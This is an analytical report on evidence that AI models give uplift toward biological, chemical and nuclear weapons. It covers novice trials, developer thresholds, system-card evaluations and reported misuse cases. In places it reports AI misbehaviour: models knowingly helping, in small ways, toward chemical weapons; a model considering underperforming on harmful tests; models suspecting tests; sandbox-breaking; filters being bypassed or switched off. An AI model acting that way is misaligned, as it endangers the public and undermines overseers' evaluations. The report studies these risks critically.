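None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and it was significant at the usual threshold among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%, P = 0.025). But the researchers tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and a simple correction would raise that P value to 0.10.

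### What can nine successes show?

Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, so chance could easily have hidden a real benefit or a real harm. The interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. In absolute terms, the range is from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. Fewer than 7% of the internet-only group succeeded, so a 7-point improvement would have roughly doubled the success rate. If two more people with models had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

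The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect, so its finding of "no significant difference" does not show that models had no effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and needed about 75 people in each group to detect a difference that large. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected, and the internet-only group's success rate was 6.6%. Given that rate, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a success rate of about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would mean about 17%.

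The trial is better evidence against a very large effect. If models had raised completion to 40%, about 31 people in the group with models would have finished instead of four. A panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had predicted that 12% would finish without models and 27% with them. They overestimated completion in both groups and wrongly expected the group with models to do better.

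Those forecasters also thought that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would correspond to a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it illustrates that the risk of an attack need not rise by the same multiple as the uplift measured in a laboratory.

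### The pooled estimate and the partial progress

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. The model accounts for differences in participants' skill and in task difficulty. It also assumes that AI's effect on one task is informative about its effect on the others, so the estimate for a task with few successes draws on the rest. For a new task of the same general kind, the model predicts a risk ratio of 1.42. If its assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all.

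The pooled estimate deserves less weight than a result from a planned analysis, because the researchers chose this method after seeing how few people had succeeded. The tasks also weren't fully independent, since participants chose which ones to attempt and had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus. Still, three of the other statistical models they tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* fairly describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that did not reach statistical significance.

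Hong and colleagues take the upper limit of 2.62 as evidence against larger effects, but it applies to a single typical task. A real project requires many tasks, and gains can multiply across them. If AI raised the chance of success 1.42-fold at each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would rise 2.9-fold. The trial showed little sign of this. The statistical model's estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32 (0.69–2.35), possibly because the same capable people tended to succeed at several of them.

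The clearest sign that models helped is how far people got before they failed. The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed each step except the final one in assembling DNA. The estimated probability that models helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks. The results for each step are not independent, however, because anyone who reached a late step had also completed the earlier ones. If more people in one group start a task, that group may stay ahead at every later step.

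People with models also succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner on average, and needed a median of three attempts instead of four. RAND's trial of chatbots for network intrusion similarly found that AI helped novices most at the start. An attacker who isn't limited to eight weeks might turn an early lead into a finished result. Hong and colleagues reasonably argue that a trial that records only complete successes will miss this.

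### The computer-based trial

The other trial took place entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions or tasks. The topics ranged from general laboratory methods to work with human pathogens. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task, and those in the AI group could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later, Claude Opus 4. Most of the researchers worked at the American company Scale AI or at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that developed some of the benchmarks.

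With models, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's abstract describes this as making novices "4.16× more accurate", with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. In the results, however, Zhang and colleagues call the interval an odds-ratio interval. The difference is easy to check from the two percentages:

- The risk ratio is 17 / 5 = 3.4.
- The odds ratio is (17 / 83) / (5 / 95) = 3.9.

The 4.16 figure is almost certainly an odds ratio, which means the novices with models were about three and a half times as accurate, not 4.16 times. Starting from 5% accuracy, an odds ratio of 4.16 would give 18.0%, which fits "over 17%" allowing for rounding, while a risk ratio of 4.16 would give 20.8%, which does not. The absolute gain was 12 or 13 percentage points, which is still a large effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the inflated claim that novices were 4.16 times more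 accurate.

The overall average conceals a wide range of results. These are the average scores on four of the tests:

| Test | Internet only | With models | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| One biology coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | no figure |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | no figure |

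Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison favors the novices, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on the two tests shown in the table. The result therefore doesn't show that a novice with a model is as capable as a virologist.

Models did not help on Long-Form Virology, a planning exercise in several parts that took up to 13 hours. The group with models scored slightly lower, but the difference was not significant. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the most important research paper for the task. Participants no longer had to find the relevant literature, which models do well, and only had to interpret it. This explanation is plausible but untested, and about 15 participants were too few to detect a modest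 benefit. Still, some of the gain on other tests may have come from finding information faster, in which case a novice who already had the right documents might gain less.

The trial's hundreds of answers came from only 57 people. Ten had no scientific background and answered all the questions on six of the benchmarks, sometimes with models and sometimes without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one long task each. Some participants had experience in evaluating or prompting language models, and most of the ten were paid staff, so they may have used the models better than ordinary novices would. But the effect was large and appeared on seven of the eight benchmarks, so the choice of participants is unlikely to explain it.

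### Why did novices gain more on paper?

Participants in both trials used nearly the same models, so differences between models can't explain the different results. The trials differed most in what counted as success. In a written test, participants can submit a model's answer as their entire answer, and about 80% of those with models asked for direct answers to questions at some point. In the laboratory, participants who got an answer from a model still had to choose materials, carry out the work and recognise when something had gone wrong.

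Small error rates also matter more in a long procedure. If a task has ten steps and a model's advice on each is right 90% of the time, all ten pieces of advice will be right only 35% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. At 98% accuracy per step, that rises to 82%. These figures are invented, and real participants could notice mistakes and start again, but the example shows how a model can do well on single questions and still leave most people unable to finish. It also suggests that a modest improvement in accuracy could greatly improve results.

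Tacit knowledge is the most familiar explanation for the laboratory result, and the Active Site trial offers some support for it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and a video can show things that are hard to convey in text, such as what a healthy sample looks like or how to hold an instrument. But 55% of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, a skill that people traditionally learn from a mentor, so the need for physical skill did not stop most novices at that stage. Hong and colleagues describe this success rate as much higher than anticipated, although it was close to the 53% in their own planning.

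Models did not, however, raise the success rate for assembling DNA. The researchers had expected them to raise it from 58.5% to 85.5%, but 18.4% of participants succeeded without models and 15.6% with them. The task depended heavily on analysis and on choosing the right materials, and the models often got these wrong. Participants with models asked for materials sooner, but were no quicker to ask for the correct ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

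*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later SecureBio and RAND analysis of the participants' conversations, supports this account. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. The distinction matters for predicting whether later models will help novices more, because developers can correct a model's errors in its next version, but a new version does not improve a beginner's manual skills.

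Users also lowered performance. In the computer-based trial, models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the models alone scored 49.2%, while novices with models scored 25.3%. Of the novices with models, 83% reported verifying an answer at least once, and about half were unsure which model to believe when answers differed. Without knowledge of the subject, though, they may have rejected good answers as well as bad ones. There were exceptions, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult questions in many fields, on which novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

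Laboratory participants may also not have made the best use of their models. They had four hours of training and sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but use varied greatly, and 40% never uploaded an image (this count excludes Claude). Heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells, which Hong and colleagues see as evidence against a simple relationship between amount of use and success. However, the odds ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavier use may still have given a real advantage. By the end of the trial, participants with models were less convinced than before that the models helped, while those without were more convinced that models would have helped them.

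Someone with more training might gain more than these novices did. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university-level biology may ask more precise questions and judge the answers better. The Active Site researchers found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but they could test this only for growing cells, and 84% of their participants were in the bottom third of the experience scale. Their trial provides very little evidence about a trained biologist who wants help in a neighbouring field.

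The laboratory trial is the more relevant of the two for estimating the risk of an attack, because an attacker has to do the physical work. But it left out some of the hardest parts of a real project. Active Site provided the laboratory and the materials, and participants never had to combine the separate tasks. Other conditions made the work harder than it might be for a real attacker, who could study at home, ask other people for help and continue for longer than eight weeks. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world.

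### Would newer models change the result?

Both trials are already old for this field. Participants in the laboratory trial got access to GPT-5 only in August 2025, for the last weeks of the trial, and the results came out six months after the final session. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that current models could do, or what people could achieve with models connected to specialised tools. The main evidence on later systems comes from tests without human participants.

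These tests suggest that models' advice has improved. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models, working alone, scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about the level of teams of leading virologists. The SecureBio and RAND analysis found that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method for assembling DNA, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. If wrong advice stopped most participants at that task, a repeat of the trial today could find a clear benefit there.

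A benefit at one task would not necessarily help novices complete the whole process. Producing the virus was also difficult, and only 18.2% of the people with models did it. Better advice might help there too, or practical skill might become the main obstacle once the advice was free of errors. Better written answers alone can't settle this, because the models in the Active Site trial had already outperformed most experts on written tests.

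Agents are harder to test in biology than in network intrusion because, in an ordinary laboratory, they still need a person to handle the samples. But an agent could help a novice more than a chatbot could, by analysing each day's results and revising the plan without waiting for the novice to ask the right question.

OpenAI has begun to test part of that ability. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine experiments, including ambiguous images and failed attempts. These tasks are closer to laboratory work than a multiple-choice test is, and they cover a skill that the Active Site novices lacked. But the test has no human participants, so it doesn't measure uplift.

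## What do developers' tests show about agents and weapons-related work?

Anthropic and OpenAI treat some of their models as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic says none of its models can yet replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a new weapon, but in June 2026 it said this judgement was much less clear than before. Most of the published evidence concerns biology, with much less on chemistry and almost none on radiological or nuclear weapons. The tests of agents mostly cover only work done on a computer.

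### How test results become a judgement

A developer usually starts with question sets, which are easy to repeat on each new model. If the model does much worse than specialists, the developer can argue that it gives little extra help. A high score is less conclusive, as Active Site's laboratory trial with novices showed, so the developer also has specialists test how much the model can help at each stage of a weapons project, which is called expert red-teaming. It may run uplift trials too. The developer then compares all the results with a written threshold. If the model reaches it, the developer adds safeguards, such as filters on dangerous questions and better protection against theft of the model.

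When developers say they are treating a model as having a dangerous capability, they often mean only that they can't rule it out. For example, Anthropic turned on stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not shown that the model would.

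Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons, so that a well-funded team could complete the whole project without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists.

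OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-1 is "High", which its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines as meaningful help that enables novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) to create known biological or chemical threats. The framework compares that help with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so a new model could rate as High even if it added nothing to what people could already get from other models. There is a higher level, "Critical", although Fortune (2025) called High the highest risk tier when OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its next models might reach it. Critical covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention.

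Anthropic has repeated its judgement with each major model. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. In September it judged the same of Claude Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". Its latest judgement, in November, was that Mythos 5.2 also falls short of CB-2. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes from the model's system card (the report that a developer publishes with a new model) and agrees.

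In July 2025, ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, became the first system that OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI did this as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. The news site tokenfeed, a weak source, reports that GPT-5.5 Instant later became the first of OpenAI's faster models to get this rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) opens with seven main points about safety, which include a Critical rating for cybersecurity but no rating for biology and chemistry.

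### Why Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 explains one of these judgements in detail. The two are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is on general sale with filters on biology and cybersecurity, while vetted partners can use Mythos 5 with the relevant filters lifted. Evaluators ran most of the tests involving people, and the question sets related to CB-1, on an earlier version with its safeguards against harmful requests removed.

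The automated tests gave these results:

| Test | Result | Anthropic's mark for notable performance |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.77 | above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.91 | above 0.80 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.56 | 0.221, the average score of experts |
| Designing DNA that order screening would miss | 2 of 10 targets | all 10, for "low concern" |
| Designing RNA sequences | above the mark | 75th percentile of 57 human participants |
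| Predicting how RNA sequences perform | above the 90th percentile | 75th percentile of the same group |

The first four tests relate to CB-1, and the model did not reach Anthropic's threshold on two of them. Anthropic still treated it as having CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic had been unable to rule out those capabilities in earlier, weaker models, so it would have needed compelling evidence to rule them out in this one. Anthropic also considered the lower score on the first virology task misleading, because the model gave shorter answers that left out small steps for which graders awarded points. Anthropic gave specialists' assessments more weight than the scores, especially in its judgement on CB-2.

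The strongest evidence that the model had reached CB-2 came from an exercise with a beneficial purpose. Six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

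Six pairs are too few to establish that. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance, so the result fits Anthropic's reading. But it could also have occurred if specialists still had a moderate advantage. Nobody did the task without the model, so the exercise can't show how large the specialists' advantage would otherwise have been or how much time the model saved. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools, about 36 times the two days each pair spent on it.

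In a second exercise, five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, planned a catastrophic biological scenario. They reported that the model gave moderate to high help at most stages and the least help with acquisition and production. Every plan had critical gaps when examined closely. Other specialists called the model the strongest they had evaluated, and several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a consultant.

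Anthropic gave two main reasons for deciding that the model fell short of CB-2. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new rather than combinations of published work. It also had poor strategic judgement. It accepted plans despite having found flaws in them, gave optimistic timelines that it later withdrew, and underestimated how errors would add up over a long project. Anthropic also noted that it could not test in a laboratory whether any of the biological designs would work.

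It added that getting the best scientific results from a model usually takes both scientific and language-model expertise. That is a good reason to expect ordinary users to get less from the model, but a weak one for the well-funded teams that CB-2 concerns, which could hire such experts. Anthropic expected that better software and prompting could reduce some of the model's other failures, such as invented citations and forgotten constraints.

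Anthropic nevertheless wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This is compatible with its decision on CB-2, because that threshold depends on whether the model can replace a specialist, not on whether it can speed up a team that already has one. For example, if the model cut the time a state laboratory with the right specialists needed to develop a weapon from three years to one, it would increase the danger without crossing CB-2. Anthropic thought it likely that Mythos 5 could both speed up such teams and materially improve their chances of success.

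Anthropic responded by adding filters that send Fable 5 users' biology questions to an older model, and by setting up a programme that gives vetted users access to the full model. It judged the risk from new weapons to be low, though higher than for any earlier model. It also acknowledged that a highly capable state might have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model if it made a determined effort, for example by stealing it. Such a state is also the most likely to have the expert team that the model could speed up.

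Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported in August that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anyone relying on a threshold needs to know both that the developer judged the model correctly and that the safeguards the threshold calls for are running.

### Which parts can outsiders check?

Readers can compare Anthropic's definitions with its reasoning, and the published test scores with Anthropic's own marks. Outside organisations produced some of the evidence. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics supplied the RNA test and graded the answers with the marking scheme it uses for people. Dyno had never published the sequences, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. The consultancy Deloitte ran a red-teaming panel, and the firm Frontier Design ran the crop exercise.

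The evidence that mattered most is much harder to check. The card summarises the specialists' ratings in words such as "moderate" and omits their individual scores and the plans they assessed. Outsiders can't repeat the work with Fable 5, because its filters block most biology research. Even approved Mythos 5 users would not have the version without safeguards that the red-teamers used. Publishing the plans would be irresponsible, but anonymous scores from each grader would show how far the graders agreed and be of little use to an attacker.

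CB-2 also has no numerical trigger. In a review of the Mythos 5.2 card, thezvi asks what higher result would have changed Anthropic's decision. Graders of the November exercise estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The June figure was 72.5 days, but for a different task, so the fall to 15 doesn't mean the newer model helps less. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one November scenario, on viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic has no published rule for combining the participants' impressions, which suggest a large benefit, with the feasibility scores, which suggest a small one.

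Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new chemical and biological weapons among the changes since the previous report. Judgements of "not CB-2" made before and after the update may therefore use slightly different definitions.

Models can also behave differently under test, and if a model holds back when it detects a test, its scores will be too low. The version of Mythos 5 without safeguards still sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on harmful biology tasks, though Anthropic thought this had little effect on the company's conclusions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the 5.2 models more often expressed suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model did.

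AISI, Frontier Design and METR all tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before its release, but testing a model is different from reviewing the developer's decision about it. Gupta and Reddie (2026) warn in *The LLM Mirage* that companies that control the tests also gain influence over which risks count. A company may prefer results that let it sell its model or results that make the model look powerful, so outsiders can't assume that its errors all run in one direction.

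### What can agents do with biological software?

The RNA test in Anthropic's card measures what an agent does with data and tools. The agent receives sequences with scores for an unnamed property, writes and runs its analysis, and proposes new sequences that should score higher. Anthropic gave each model two hours of computing with its tools and eight attempts. Mythos 5's average passed the 75th percentile of the human participants, who had two to three hours. One of its attempts beat the best participant on design.

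In another version of the test, Anthropic gave the models eight reports from earlier attempts and asked them to improve on those methods. Mythos 5 did better on most measures, which Anthropic saw as evidence that it can learn from earlier results. But the models also had 24 hours instead of two and twice as many tokens, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reports.

Another test used 1,000 unpublished variants of the outer shell of a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy. Agents had to predict which variants would assemble correctly. In some versions, they could use a protein language model (a program trained on protein sequences) or build one themselves from public data. Mythos 5 had the highest median score in every version. Several earlier Claude models did worse with public data on a related virus than with reasoning alone, apparently because the data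 misled them.

Anthropic describes both tests as necessary but insufficient signs of an ability to design new biological sequences or predict how they behave. Neither test required the agent to make anything, and the second had no human participants for comparison. None of the chemical and biological tests in the Mythos 5 card had an agent operate laboratory equipment, so the card contains no evidence of how well an agent could carry out and correct physical experiments.

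Producing working viruses with specialised AI models still takes extensive laboratory screening. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written by an intern at the Washington think tank, describes a study in which scientists used models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect only bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 (about 5%) worked. The study also required expert researchers and purpose-trained models. A well-equipped laboratory can tolerate a 95% failure rate, but a novice who has to make and test each design probably can't. The study didn't use a general-purpose agent, so tests of chatbots and agents may miss risks from specialised software that experts run themselves.

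### The computer-use finding of February 2026

A model may help with a weapon, even if only in minor ways, because nothing stops it. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were more open to harmful misuse in some settings where they operated a computer. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns*, this included "knowingly supporting — in small ways — efforts toward chemical weapon development".

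The finding concerns the models' willingness to help and does not show that they gave anyone more help than an ordinary search would have. Axios gives no rate, so the cases could have been common or very rare in the tests. It also doesn't say whether the filters that protect Anthropic's customers were on, although Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 under AI Safety Level 3, which includes such filters.

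Still, the finding is directly relevant to agents, because each of their actions can look harmless on its own. A safeguard that examines one message at a time could miss a purpose that becomes clear only over the whole task. But the word "knowingly" suggests that, in at least some cases, the models recognised the purpose and helped anyway. If so, better detection by the models would not by itself have prevented that help.

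### Chemical weapons

Most of the public detail on chemical weapons in Anthropic's tests comes from the Mythos 5 card. Red-teamers rated the model's help at or near specialist level in a few areas, and their ratings were higher than the median for biology. In a separate trial, seven chemists with PhDs planned a project using the model, while three others did so with only the internet. The card calls the participants non-experts, presumably because they did not specialise in weapons. Those with the model reported moderate help, and Anthropic calls their advantage over the internet-only group significant.

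With groups this small, only an extreme result could be statistically significant. Pairing each chemist who had the model with each who didn't gives 21 pairs, and a standard rank test would reach the usual 5% threshold only if the chemist with the model did better in at least 20 of them. The card doesn't publish the scores, and "significant" may just mean large. The trial is also weak evidence about CB-1, which concerns people with a basic technical background, because all ten participants had doctorates.

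The model made mistakes in arithmetic and chemical notation, and its estimates changed when participants repeated a question. It presented invented numbers as confidently as sourced ones, so users had to recalculate them to find the errors. Its plans were plausible on paper, but it could not overcome the physical uncertainties or the difficulty of scaling up. A trained chemist might catch the model's mistakes, which could explain why it gave more useful help to people with more expertise.

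CSIS reports that in 2025 AISI found leading models scored higher than experts on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. This is useful confirmation from a government body, but the tests covered general scientific knowledge and did not measure how much closer the models would bring anyone to a weapon.

### Radiological and nuclear weapons

Even less has been published on radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a section on CBRN evaluations, but its threat models and nearly all the tests in that section focused on biology. The Mythos 5 card drops the CBRN label and has no section on radiological or nuclear weapons. The planning trial by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues included a nuclear part, but only as a paper exercise.

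Anthropic has also worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile. In August 2025 the company announced that they had jointly built a filter to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as students' questions. The filter was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. This figure does not measure how much a model could help someone who got past the filter, and the agency's findings on that question are not public.

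Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing in October 2026 is broader but vaguer. *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes its statement that the company's most capable models could meaningfully assist people seeking "chemical, biological, or other dangerous weapons". The quoted passage doesn't name the other weapons. Companies list possible dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the statement is not evidence that Anthropic found in a test that its models could help with nuclear weapons.

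### Secrecy or materials?

One explanation for this silence is that developers and governments know more than they publish. The United States classifies much information about nuclear weapons by law, and publishing a model's correct answers in detail could help someone build a weapon. The NNSA's involvement fits this explanation, because testing took place but the public learned only about the filter. When Anthropic explained its focus on biology, it also noted that governments know things about hostile groups' plans and intentions that companies don't.

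The other explanation is that there is less to find. CSIS argues that, of the weapons it considers, nuclear weapons remain by far the hardest for an ordinary person to make, because a model can't supply fissile material, specialised facilities or the authority of a state. Anthropic said it put biology first partly because equipment and supplies for biological work had become cheaper and easier to get, so lack of knowledge might now be a larger share of the remaining barrier. It also feared biological weapons more because their effects could spread far beyond the original target.

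The difficulty of getting materials probably explains much of why developers run fewer tests of nuclear risk, but secrecy better explains why they publish so little about the tests they do run. The materials argument is also weaker for radiological weapons, which do not require the same rare material as a nuclear bomb. If materials were the whole explanation, developers would have reason to publish at least a general assessment of the radiological risk.

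Neither explanation for the silence is reassuring about states. David Allison and Stephen Herzog argue in a 2025 paper, cited by CSIS, that AI may lower technical barriers for countries that already have scientists, industry and civilian nuclear facilities. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes a meeting of more than 100 specialists in April 2026 and argues that AI companies may notice a new capability first but need weapons experts to judge whether it matters. Herzog helped write both papers, so they don't independently support each other. But a country with its own nuclear industry has already overcome much of the materials barrier, and no published trial has measured what a model would add to such a programme.

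## Who has sought weapons guidance from AI systems, and what did they gain?

State-linked scientists, anonymous ChatGPT users and a suspected toxin plotter have reportedly consulted AI systems about work that could contribute to a biological or chemical weapon. No public case shows that anyone then used such help to hurt people with a CBRN weapon. Most accounts establish that a person asked for help, and some offer evidence that the person received usable help, but very few include much about whether the person acted on it.

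News stories often mix these cases with tests. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that a chatbot told the Stanford microbiologist David Relman how to plan a massacre while he was testing the product for the AI company that had hired him. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which the US Government Accountability Office got four chatbots to supply information for hypothetical attacks.

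### Five biological cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which also describes intrusions by GTG-20006 and others, gives five examples of biological research done with Claude that worried the company. Anthropic believes no company had previously published such evidence from its own platform. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

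In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to give a virus new or stronger properties, including the ability to spread more easily. Such research can help vaccine developers, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, yet they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude. It banned the accounts and informed governments and other AI companies, but the platform's operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit some of the project's research outputs, so Anthropic infers that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

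Another researcher, also in an unsupported region, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how a virus adapts to new hosts. Anthropic was concerned because a version that spread easily among people could cause a pandemic. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that these gave mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis. The company describes the research plan as very early, but also cites the case as evidence that active laboratory programmes are developing the skills and materials to make more dangerous pathogens. The published support for that broader claim is circumstantial. Labels on the researcher's data suggested that the group probably had samples of the virus.

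Claude gave fuller help to a reseller's customer, who used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The application was for a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. The filter did not block the work because the project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen what makes a virus harmful.

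The other two users worked on toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One built a catalogue of natural toxins and software to optimise them, saying the aim was to find painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned several toxins on a computer for a national research programme and told Claude to be vague in progress reports about what some of them were. The filter let nearly all of this through. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons, and these were scientists working on new compounds. The company banned both users for accessing Claude from an unsupported region, so the bans don't mean it found that either was working on a weapon.

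None of the five is an established case of deliberate misuse. Anthropic concedes that it can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical research that has both peaceful and hostile uses. It points to Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought their work was basic or defensive. In such a programme, even a complete record of a scientist's conversations with Claude might not reveal what the work was for. But the comparison can make any innocent project look suspicious, because a scientist who writes vague progress reports may be hiding weapons work or just keeping unpublished results from rivals.

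Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm, though Anthropic does not say how many. It concludes that researchers linked to such states routinely get around its restrictions and use Claude for dual-use work, but says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats. Evading the restrictions is weak evidence of hostile purpose, because a scientist in an unsupported country has to do so to use Claude for anything, including curing a disease.

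It is also unclear how much these scientists gained. An hour is very little time for a full grant application, but a virologist could presumably have written one without Claude, and a better application doesn't make an experiment work. Anthropic had more concrete evidence that users had acted in its six conventional-weapons cases, which fall outside CBRN. One group in Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success.

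### Hundreds of ChatGPT users

On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons after OpenAI upgraded it in summer 2025. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) summarises the investigation, and Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026) gives more detail on its sources. The Journal relied on current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers, and researchers who study biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries were about poisons, so fewer people asked about biological weapons than the headlines imply.

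Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter. Employees thought that even high-school biology students could have followed some of the instructions, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Hundreds of people asked, but nobody has published how many got an accurate answer. CybersecAsia's wording could suggest that all of them did.

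An accurate answer may still not be usable. In Active Site's trial, models that excelled on written tests gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory. Experts who read instructions can also fill in missing steps from their own knowledge without noticing. Futurism quotes Alex Sanderford, who leads safety policy and enforcement at Anthropic, distinguishing "plausible-sounding text" from what someone would need to act. He was discussing other expert tests and defending his own industry's products, but experts cited by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, also caution that chatbots alone don't suddenly make complex biological weapons easy to produce. This is less reassuring about simple poisons, which may take far less laboratory skill and were the subject of most of the ChatGPT queries.

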